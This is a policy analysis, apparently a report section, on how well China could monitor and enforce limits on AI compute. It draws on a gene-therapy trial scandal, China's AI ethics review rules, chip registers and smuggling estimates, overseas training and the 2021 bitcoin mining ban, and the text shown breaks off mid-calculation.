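The committee ended the study two days after the girl's death, and the public heard nothing about it for almost 16 months. In February 2026 the team published its animal research in Nature without mentioning her. An investigation by Science and Retraction Watch made the story public only in July. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) describes the investigation. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, told Borrell that the case "shows the gap between what is intended and what has been put in place".

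In November, city officials announced the dismissal of the two main researchers and barred both from state science projects for five years. The committee's chair received a serious warning from the Party. The published findings mention no prosecution. Before the inquiry reported, the only penalty had been a modest fine that the hospital paid to a local health authority, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris*. The article also notes that the US government once gave an American researcher a similar five-year ban over a gene-therapy trial, so the lapse was not unique to China.

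The Shanghai case raises more concern about ethics committees than He Jiankui's, because He had to forge his approval, whereas the Shanghai team got a real one from a leading hospital. In *The M Case*, Qiu (2026), a bioethicist at Renmin University, argues that the committee was a rubber stamp and that the rules had "essentially not been implemented" there. The inquiry's account is slightly less critical, since it credits the committee with at least asking the right question.

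The 2026 regulation might have helped, because the hospital would have had to send the ministry its animal data and proof of who was paying. But the penalties for failing to report are light. A hospital that doesn't report a severe reaction is first ordered to do so, and if it ignores the order, it is fined at most 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. The fine for hiding the records can be ten times as much, which is still small for a large hospital. A similar penalty would give an AI company little reason to report that it had lost control of a model.

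### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a measure of how well Chinese institutions comply with any of these rules. There are no national figures on how often ethics committees reject projects or how many violations go unreported. The available evidence is a series of cases, mostly uncovered by journalists. Jane Qiu, a science writer in Beijing, reports in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (2026) that a death in another gene-editing trial went undisclosed for about 15 months. Several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients. The Straits Times mentions a third death, in a trial of another company's therapy.

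Clinics and private ventures are probably harder to supervise than famous hospitals. Jane Qiu notes that patients were travelling to China for unproven stem-cell treatments as early as 2006, and that a decade later online advertisements for bogus immunotherapies spread until the health ministry intervened. In April 2026 the ministry was still trying to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). Limiting trials to top hospitals makes violations easier to define, but regulators still have to find the clinics that break the rule.

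He Jiankui returned to research after leaving prison in April 2022. Within months he announced a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for a muscle disease. In 2023 he proposed editing human embryos again, this time to study protection against Alzheimer's disease, though he said he would not start a pregnancy and would need official permission. A private university in Wuhan hired him that year and later parted with him. By 2025, he said, the authorities were holding his passport. The state can clearly watch a scientist once he is notorious. No further gene-edited baby in China has come to light, which could mean that the ban works, that few people want to break it, or that someone has broken it in secret.

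### Which AI projects need outside experts

The 2023 science-wide measures apply to research and development, so they reach AI models that the registration rules miss because nobody has released them. Three of the seven kinds of project that need a second review involve AI:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion;
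- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry safety or health risks.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate ethics measures for AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. The measures keep essentially the same three categories. A company must describe its algorithms, data, funding, expected uses and emergency plans to its own committee or to an outside "service centre", which normally decides within 30 days. Among other things, reviewers must consider whether users can control the system and intervene in it. A committee that took this seriously could ask a frontier developer useful questions.

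But the categories fit frontier AI badly, because none of them depends on how much compute a training run uses or how capable the model is. A company might train a model purely to help its engineers design the next one. That model would not address the public or run a hospital ward, so the company's committee could reasonably decide that it doesn't need review by outside experts. A general chatbot probably does belong on the list, because it can influence opinion. But Article 26 lets a company skip the second review if the registration process for generative AI already covers ethics. The outside check is then the Cyberspace Administration's review, which is mostly about content.

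Private companies apply to a provincial department for the second review, while centrally owned companies apply to a ministry. Zhejiang province would therefore choose the experts who examine Alibaba's and DeepSeek's projects, even though it has strong reasons to want both companies to succeed. A company that breaks the rules faces the existing penalties in China's cybersecurity, data, privacy and science laws. The science law's sanctions include reclaiming state grants and barring people from state-funded projects, which would have little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

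Geopolitechs compares the new system to the regulation of drugs and medical research. The comparison seems generous to the new system if it refers to drug approval, because a drug company needs a national regulator's permission, while an AI company's own committee reviews its work first. The Shanghai trial is a better comparison, and AI committees will face at least as much commercial pressure as a hospital's committee.

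Beijing could strengthen the system quite easily. The industry and science ministries can change the list at any time, so they could add training runs above a set number of FLOP without a new law. They could also send those projects to a national panel. Finding independent reviewers would be harder, as it is for testing models before release.

### Embryos and training runs

Frontier training is far more expensive than embryo editing. Regalado described CRISPR as cheap and easy to deploy, and He Jiankui could pay for his own experiment. The 10,000 H200 chips in the earlier example would cost around $300 million at $30,000 each, not counting electricity and the large building needed to house them.

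Fewer people can train a frontier model than can edit an embryo. China has 645 institutions offering assisted reproduction, according to a headline on the National Health Commission's website, and many employ people who handle embryos every day. Only about ten Chinese companies can train a frontier model. Each large training run also involves many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. The AI ethics measures require channels for such reports, but unlike the biomedical regulation, they provide no reward or protection for people who report.

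Commercial incentives make AI harder to control than gene-edited babies. There is no legal market for gene-edited babies, and He Jiankui's experiment brought China mainly embarrassment. AI companies can earn billions from a better model, and the government wants them to build it. In this respect AI is closer to gene therapy, where officials also wanted fast growth and let hospitals largely supervise themselves.

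Secrecy may also be a bigger problem for AI than for gene editing. Both gene-editing teams wanted their work in Nature, and their efforts to publish helped journalists find the trials. Chinese AI developers often publish detailed technical reports, but they don't need to write one about a model they keep for themselves.

High costs and small numbers make enforcement easier only when the research needs a great deal of compute. Engineers can test a new training method on small models with a few dozen chips, and the method may later make a large model much more capable. If China banned work on systems that can change their own objectives, which Gao Wen was willing to restrict, much of the early research would resemble He Jiankui's, in that a small team could do it cheaply and the responsible officials would depend on the laboratory's own committee or an informant to find out.

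## What Beijing can see of its AI chips and data centres

To enforce a limit on compute, Beijing would need a record of who holds the chips, and it does not appear to have one. Several agencies keep records that it could combine into a fairly good list of large data centres. The list would be much less reliable about the chips inside them, because smugglers brought in a large share of them. It would also leave out the clusters that Chinese companies use abroad.

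### Records the state already has

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and energy approvals | Local planners, under the NDRC | Location, planned power, declared owner | Chips that operators install or swap later |
| Electricity meters | Grid companies | Location, power actually used | Chip type, tenants, workload |
| Computing network platforms | Industry ministry and NDRC | Capacity that operators offer for rent, sometimes chip type | Clusters that companies keep for themselves |
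| Customs declarations | Customs | Type and value of hardware, importer | Misdescribed goods, later resale |
| State procurement notices | Public bodies that buy | Buyer, price, sometimes the chip model | Private companies |
| Cloud providers' logs | The providers | Customer, number of chips, hours of use | Developers' own clusters |

Nearly every large site goes through an approval process before it is built. The NDRC requires an energy review for any project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 570 H200s with their cooling, so even a data centre far too small for frontier training needs a review. But local governments handle most of the reviews, and they want the investment. The paperwork also goes out of date. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more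 than 1,000 data centres and describes a fleet that operators built for small customers and later used to meet demand from AI.

Electricity meters don't go out of date in this way. Two companies owned by the central government supply power to most of the country, and a regional company supplies western Inner Mongolia, where there are several big AI sites. But meter readings don't show whether a site is using H200s or Huawei chips, or whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

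The national computing network is the closest thing Beijing has to a register of AI chips and data centres. Since 2022 the East Data, West Compute programme has steered new data centres towards eight hubs, and officials have set up platforms where operators list spare capacity. A 2025 plan from the industry ministry called for standard identifiers for computing resources and for linking up public computing power across the country by 2028. But the network is meant to help customers find idle chips, so a developer that uses its whole cluster around the clock has no spare capacity to list.

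The industry ministry also publishes totals. In mid-2025 it put China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), about the equivalent of 790,000 H200s. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a target more than twelve times as high. Local officials now have reason to count generously, because more computing power looks like progress, but under a ceiling they would have reason to leave some out. Beijing should therefore not expect reporting to stay as accurate as it is now.

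Cloud providers could give Beijing some idea of what the chips are doing, which the other records lack. A provider knows from its billing which customer reserved 10,000 chips for a month. China has no general rule requiring providers to report such bookings. The government could write one quickly, and some of the largest providers are state-owned phone companies. Beijing would still have to rely on developers to report on the clusters they own.

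### How much computing power China has

Outsiders usually measure China's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip about as fast as the H200 but with less memory. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and estimated use of Western cloud services to reach about 2.7 million, but stressed how uncertain the figure was. The next day a colleague who had not seen that figure published an estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much computing China's AI services seem to need, but conceded that both counts could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

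*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, implies a somewhat lower total of about 2 million chips physically in China at the end of 2025, of which roughly a third had been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at about 10%.

These totals are more than twice the ministry's figure. Six months of growth and different ways of counting explain some of the gap. Unreported grey-market chips may also explain part of it, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

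Estimates of data-centre capacity vary even more. Everlyn and colleagues found published figures that differed by a factor of 15. They counted more than 24 gigawatts in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public.

Beijing's uncertainty is probably much smaller, since it can read meters and summon operators. The industry is also concentrated. According to Everlyn and colleagues, one internet company leases about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, so an honest answer from that company would account for that share.

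### How the smuggled chips get in

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimated how many reached China despite the ban by looking at both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

At the export end, the researchers added up every alleged case of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, for a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their middle estimate was that about a quarter of the trade had been detected. At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For example, 75 dealers each selling 2,000 chips a year would sell 150,000 in total, not counting chips that buyers get without a dealer.

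The central estimate from the export end was about 530,000, and the one from the Chinese end was about 700,000. Combining them produced 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, did much of the early work on the market inside China, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* covers chips that never enter the country and gives an even wider range.

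| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled compute, 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled compute to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Compute that Chinese companies could be renting | None | 670,000–9 million |

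Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that had no room to store or use most of them. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Malaysia is checking whether the company's local unit re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November and that Singapore said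 it would continue its own investigation. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

The smaller cases follow a similar route. According to Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), a front company buys the hardware legally in the United States, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment. One front company in Tampa, Florida, was called Janford Realtor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that some smugglers relabelled the goods on the way.

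Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have found similar schemes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore has charged five people in one case, most recently a company director who faces 41 charges over 917 servers. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) explains that servers from Dell and Supermicro went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

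### Does Beijing know?

All of these prosecutions took place outside China. Beijing is more likely to know about the trade and not mind than to be unaware of it, because the trade is much less hidden inside China than outside.

Selling these chips is not illegal under Chinese law, as Epoch AI points out, and CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Public institutions buy them too. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for the six months to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The buyers had bundled the chips into larger contracts and used obscure suppliers, probably more to avoid attention from Washington than from Beijing.

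Customs data point the same way. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and an exporter may record only their next stop. But if most of the gap is due to smuggling, the importers declared the servers to Chinese customs and the false paperwork was filed in Malaysia.

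A government that tolerates a trade should be able to restrict it if its aims change. Beijing did something similar in 2025. After Washington lifted its ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip because it wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. In October, the Financial Times reported that teams of customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports. But smuggled chips would be harder to stop than H20s, which arrived openly with Nvidia's paperwork. Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market grew again afterwards.

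Beijing can know about the chip trade in general without knowing who owns the chips. A customs record lists the importer, often a small trading company, and the chips may change hands several times after that. Officials who have decided not to interfere with the trade also have little reason to trace them.

### Training abroad

Chinese developers can use chips in other countries instead of smuggling them into China. People at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai told Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, that frontier training still depended largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers used through foreign partners (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). If this is right, a register that covered only chips inside China would miss many of the most important training runs.

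Some Chinese developers do the heavy training in foreign data centres and use weaker chips in China to serve their customers, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) ("The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute are rising"). The industry calls this "train abroad, run at home". Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

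Some Chinese companies rent data centres overseas, and others build them. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies have been building data centres in Southeast Asia for two years. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in the region, and that DeepSeek was an exception because it had stocked up on Nvidia chips earlier. Caijing reported that a White House official accused Moonshot AI in July 2026 of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. The Chinese foreign ministry's reply did not address the details.

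A case from 2025 shows how little of this a government might notice. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used a rented data centre there and planned to take the finished models home. Their company had first signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that when Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre's owner asked the company to register a subsidiary in Malaysia.

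Chinese officials cannot inspect a data centre in Johor, but Beijing has considerable power over the parent company. A company that builds a cluster abroad generally has to file the investment with the NDRC and the commerce ministry. One that rents a cluster and pays from an account in China has to report contracts above $50,000 to the tax office. Sending personal or "important" data abroad can require a security assessment, though ordinary text from the web probably falls outside that rule. When a developer registers a chatbot for the Chinese public, the Cyberspace Administration could demand to know where it was trained.

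The simplest method would be to order each parent company to declare every cluster it controls or rents, and to hold its executives responsible for the declaration. This would work best on large companies with audited accounts, and less well on a subsidiary that rents clusters with foreign earnings or a nominally independent company that trains a model on a developer's behalf. Officials could ask to see the contracts and invoices, but they would need the host government's help to inspect machines abroad.

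### The American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, renting chips abroad was mostly legal under US law. Then Washington began to require a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 the figure is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so

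12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that this covers almost any AI data centre. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a further requirement to look for indirect Chinese ownership.

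The effect was quick. Yicai Global reported that by 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, already considered much of the investment lost.

The rule has mixed effects for Beijing. Some training may move back to China, where officials can see it more easily, but developers that stay abroad now have a strong reason to hide behind companies with no visible link to China. There may be precedents for this even in the United States. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies there had bought Nvidia chips and leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

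### Why owners would hide their chips

If Beijing announced a register of AI chips, a company that listed 10,000 smuggled B200s would risk American penalties. The register could reach Washington through a leak, a hack or an agreement that lets foreign inspectors read it. The US could then put the company on its trade blacklist, and the company's executives could be arrested when they travel. The company would have little to fear from Chinese law, which it may not have broken.

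Chinese companies take this threat seriously. Graylin found that removal from American blacklists was the most common request Chinese contacts made, well ahead of tariff relief. Chinese developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have more to lose than they did a few years ago.

An owner who thinks only about money will declare the chips if

p × F > q × L

Here p is the chance that Chinese inspectors find undeclared chips, F is what the company then loses, q is the chance that a declaration reaches Washington, and L is the loss that follows. If L is $2 billion and q is 25%, declaring costs an expected $500 million. To make hiding chips cost more than that, Beijing would have to threaten a loss above $5 billion if the chance of discovery were 10%, or above $1 billion if it were 50%. These invented figures show why spot checks would help more than bigger fines. A ceiling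 would make hiding chips even more attractive, because a company that declared too many would lose the use of some.

Beijing can threaten founders with punishments worse than a fine, but it may not want to, because it has its own reasons to avoid a written record. Washington would learn from a complete register which smuggling routes worked and which companies depended on them. The register would also document a trade that Chinese officials have never had to acknowledge.

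### Amnesty and confidential registers

A Chinese amnesty would not help much, since Beijing has little to forgive beyond some unpaid import duty. Owners would need Washington to promise not to punish them for chips they declared. The United States has made similar offers to its own taxpayers. Between 2009 and 2018, more than 56,000 of them disclosed hidden foreign accounts under one such programme and paid $11.1 billion. They came forward partly because Swiss banks had begun to hand over names, a pressure that owners of smuggled chips don't yet face.

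Congress would probably strongly oppose an amnesty, which would let Chinese companies keep chips they had obtained illegally. Rumours of one would also encourage others to smuggle in more before the deadline. Negotiators could limit the amnesty to chips that arrived before a date already past. A chip's model gives a rough check on when it arrived, since nobody could have smuggled a B300 before Nvidia began shipping it. Washington could also offer to take companies off its blacklists, which they already want, in return for full declarations.

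A confidential register might be easier to agree on. Owners would report to a small Chinese office, and foreigners would see only totals, or the capacity of each site without the owner's name. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules to protect companies' secrets during inspections. But an inspector who found a B300 in a Chinese data centre would have evidence of a violation, regardless of what was in the register, while an H200 could be there under licence. Hiding the chip's model would protect the owner but make it much harder to check how much computing power the site had.

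If Beijing imposed a limit on its own, without foreign inspectors, it could keep the register entirely secret. Owners would still have to trust the government not to hand it over as part of a later agreement.

### Chips made in China

Most of these problems don't apply to Chinese-made chips. Huawei and a handful of smaller companies design nearly all of them, and each knows who its first buyers are, so Beijing could build a register from their sales records. Owners also have little reason to hide these chips, because the government encourages them to buy Chinese.

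Huawei knows some of its customers very well. DeepSeek has rewritten much of its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Ascends by 2028, or even 2027. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascends at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Sites of this size are visible in satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used such images and public documents to study one of Huawei's own sites in the region. They estimated that it could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware, and could see where villages had been removed to make room for it. Since two researchers abroad could do this, the NDRC should be able to do it easily.

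Huawei has some incentive to hide things. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor. American prosecutors would be interested in sales records that showed exactly how many such chips Huawei had used.

For now, Chinese chips are also too few to make up for what Beijing can't see. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But production is growing, and a register would become easier to build each year that developers buy more of Huawei's Ascend chips and fewer smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. American export controls are pushing developers to make that switch, but they also give owners their main reason to hide the foreign chips they already hold.

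## Cutting off computing power: the 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

To enforce a compute limit, a government has to know where the chips are and be able to switch them off. China's closest experience of such a shutdown is its 2021 ban on bitcoin mining. That summer, officials in several provinces shut down warehouses full of specialised computers within about a month, though much of the mining later came back.

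Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. More guesses mean more winnings, so miners buy as many machines as they can and put them where electricity is cheapest.

Each guess is a hash, and the industry measures its computing power as hashrate, usually in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) a second. China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). So mining was already growing faster elsewhere before the ban.

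### Two days' notice in Sichuan

On 21 May 2021 a financial committee of the State Council promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. Reuters described this as part of a series of measures to control financial risks. The provinces then worked out how to carry out the crackdown. Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia acted first, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Inner Mongolia, with about 8% of the world's hashrate, had its own energy targets and objected to the mines' use of coal power.

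Sichuan had less reason to act, since its mines ran mostly on hydropower. Many of the machines were also there in June, because miners moved them to Sichuan every year for the rainy season's cheap electricity. Rauchs found that during 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to under 10%.

On Friday 18 June, Sichuan's planning and energy officials listed 26 suspected mines and gave the local branch of State Grid, the country's main power company, until Sunday to cut off their power. The planning officials were to track electricity use and report on it daily, according to the South China Morning Post. Power suppliers had a week to check their other customers, cut off any miners they found and report back. Local governments also had to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", AFP (2021) reported.

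The 26 mines were easy to find because they had come forward. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining* reports that they had tried to work with the government, had set up in designated industrial zones and had registered. Smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, where the State Grid could not detect them, and The Block expected the order to work less well on them. If Beijing ever asks owners of AI chips to register, some may be reluctant because the registered miners lost their electricity first.

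World hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share before the crackdown, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). It reached its lowest point on 27 June, a week after the Sichuan deadline.

### The September notice

Beijing issued detailed national rules only after most of the large mines had closed. On 24 September the NDRC and ten other agencies published a notice that put mining on the list of industries to eliminate. The agencies banned new projects immediately and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Beijing would also count new projects against local governments when it assessed their energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

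The agencies had evidently learned how miners were getting around the provincial orders. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) notes that the notice explicitly barred small hydropower companies from supplying mines and banned running mines under the name of data centres. Any mine still operating had to pay an extra 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged an extra 1 yuan, which more than doubled a typical commercial price of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan.

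Courts stopped enforcing contracts connected with mining, on the ground that it wasted energy and offended public order. One company sued its hosting provider for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost during power cuts, but recovered nothing. Mining became riskier even without inspections, because a miner whose landlord or supplier broke a contract had little hope of compensation.

### Finding miners, and officials who hid them

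Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares out the winnings, so their machines stay in contact with it over the internet. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators could trace these connections to a location and then to an electricity account. In the autumn of 2021, Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining. Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average per address of

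260,000 / (4,500 × 24) ≈ 2.4 kilowatts

That is less power than one modern mining machine draws. A rich province that tried hard could find very small miners, at least if they had not disguised their connections.

About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, and some of their owners did not know their computers were mining. In November, Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had detected mining on its computers. Most of the machines were infected with malware that mined for someone else.

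Officials also targeted miners who posed as data or storage businesses, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021). In Shanghai, every data-centre operator had to inspect its own sites and sign a pledge by 25 June 2022 not to mine. Shanghai's industry and planning commissions threatened higher electricity prices and a mark on the city's credit records for any company that broke the pledge.

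The best-known punishment was that of Xiao Yi, the former Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. According to The Block (2021), his government had promised land and political support for a centre that could hold half a million "super servers", without saying explicitly that they would mine cryptocurrency. The company behind the centre ran more than 160,000 mining machines at one point. Shen reports in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* that the mining used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity.

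Prosecutors said Xiao hid this by ordering departments to falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity, according to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*. The meters were presumably accurate, but the officials reporting the readings misreported what the power was used for.

In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison. He had also taken more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). Bribery on that scale can bring a life sentence by itself, so it is hard to know how much his aid to crypto mining contributed to the sentence.

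### How much mining really stopped

The usual figures for the ban come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where Rauchs worked. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) covers the return of Chinese mining, and CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) covers the months around the ban. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the American mining company Luxor, published later estimates in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and the most recent ones in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

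| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| June 2021 | 34% | CoinDesk |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12% | Philpot |

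The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. The hashrate that reappeared in September was 30 exahashes a second. Producing that would take about 300,000 machines running at 100 terahashes (10¹⁴ guesses) a second each, roughly what a top machine could do at the time. Nobody could have found buildings and power for that many machines in a month.

The Cambridge researchers relied on four pools with about 37% of the network's computing power, and the pools located miners by their internet addresses. A miner in Sichuan could appear to be in Germany by connecting through a server there. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together had about 9% of the world's reported hashrate, although Rauchs knew of little or no real mining in either. That was roughly 11 exahashes a second, more than a third of the hashrate that appeared in China a month later. CoinDesk's explanation is that Chinese miners hid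 their locations when the ban looked serious, then stopped hiding them when it seemed less frightening.

*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) takes the opposite view, that large-scale hiding was unlikely, because the world's total hashrate fell in step with China's reported share. This is good evidence against hiding in June, since miners can fake their location but not the total. It is weaker evidence for August, because the total had partly recovered by then and couldn't alone show whether the returning machines were in Texas or Sichuan. Most likely, nearly all the big mines shut down in June and a sizeable minority secretly restarted within weeks.

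The later figures are rough too. Hashrate Index estimates each country's share from a mix of pool data, machine sales and the software miners install, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's. CryptoQuant, another data company, put China's share at 15–20% in late 2025, when Hashrate Index put it at 14%.

China's share of the network can also fall while its mining grows. Before the ban, the whole network peaked at around 200 exahashes a second, so China's 46% would have been about 90. Philpot estimates that China was at 115 in June 2026. If that is roughly right, miners in China now do more computing in secret than they did openly before the ban, although newer machines need much less electricity for the same amount of computing.

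Philpot partly credits enforcement in Xinjiang for an 8% fall in Chinese mining over the year to June 2026. The world total rose slightly over the same period, which supports this explanation. But in the last three months of that period, a slump in the bitcoin price cut mining by 6% worldwide but only 4% in China, so there was little sign of a new crackdown that spring.

### Why the miners came back

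In late 2025 a miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region had a lot of electricity it could not send elsewhere, and that new mining projects were under construction. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) also quotes an unnamed source at a maker of mining machines, who blamed cash-strapped local governments for building too many data centres. An empty data centre with a power connection is attractive to miners, and whoever owes money on it has good reason to rent it to them.

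Bitcoin prices reached a record that October. Beijing also seemed less hostile to digital currencies and was considering allowing ones backed by the yuan, according to Reuters. The ban stayed in force, but the power shortages that had made mining a nuisance in 2021 had given way to surpluses in some regions.

Beijing had also not restricted the supply of mining machines. Canaan, a large manufacturer based in Singapore, told Reuters that it was legal to develop, make and sell them in China. China provided 2.8% of Canaan's revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A government determined to stop mining would probably have started by restricting such sales.

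So mining probably revived more because officials lacked the will to enforce the ban than because they lacked the ability. Officials who could trace a single machine in Jiangsu in 2021 could probably have found whole warehouses in Xinjiang four years later. Xinjiang is vast and remote, though, and TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) could not confirm how much mining took place there or whether rumours of police raids were true.

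### A training run compared with hidden mining

Suppose that a Chinese developer secretly wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At the rate assumed earlier, an H200 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The developer therefore needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

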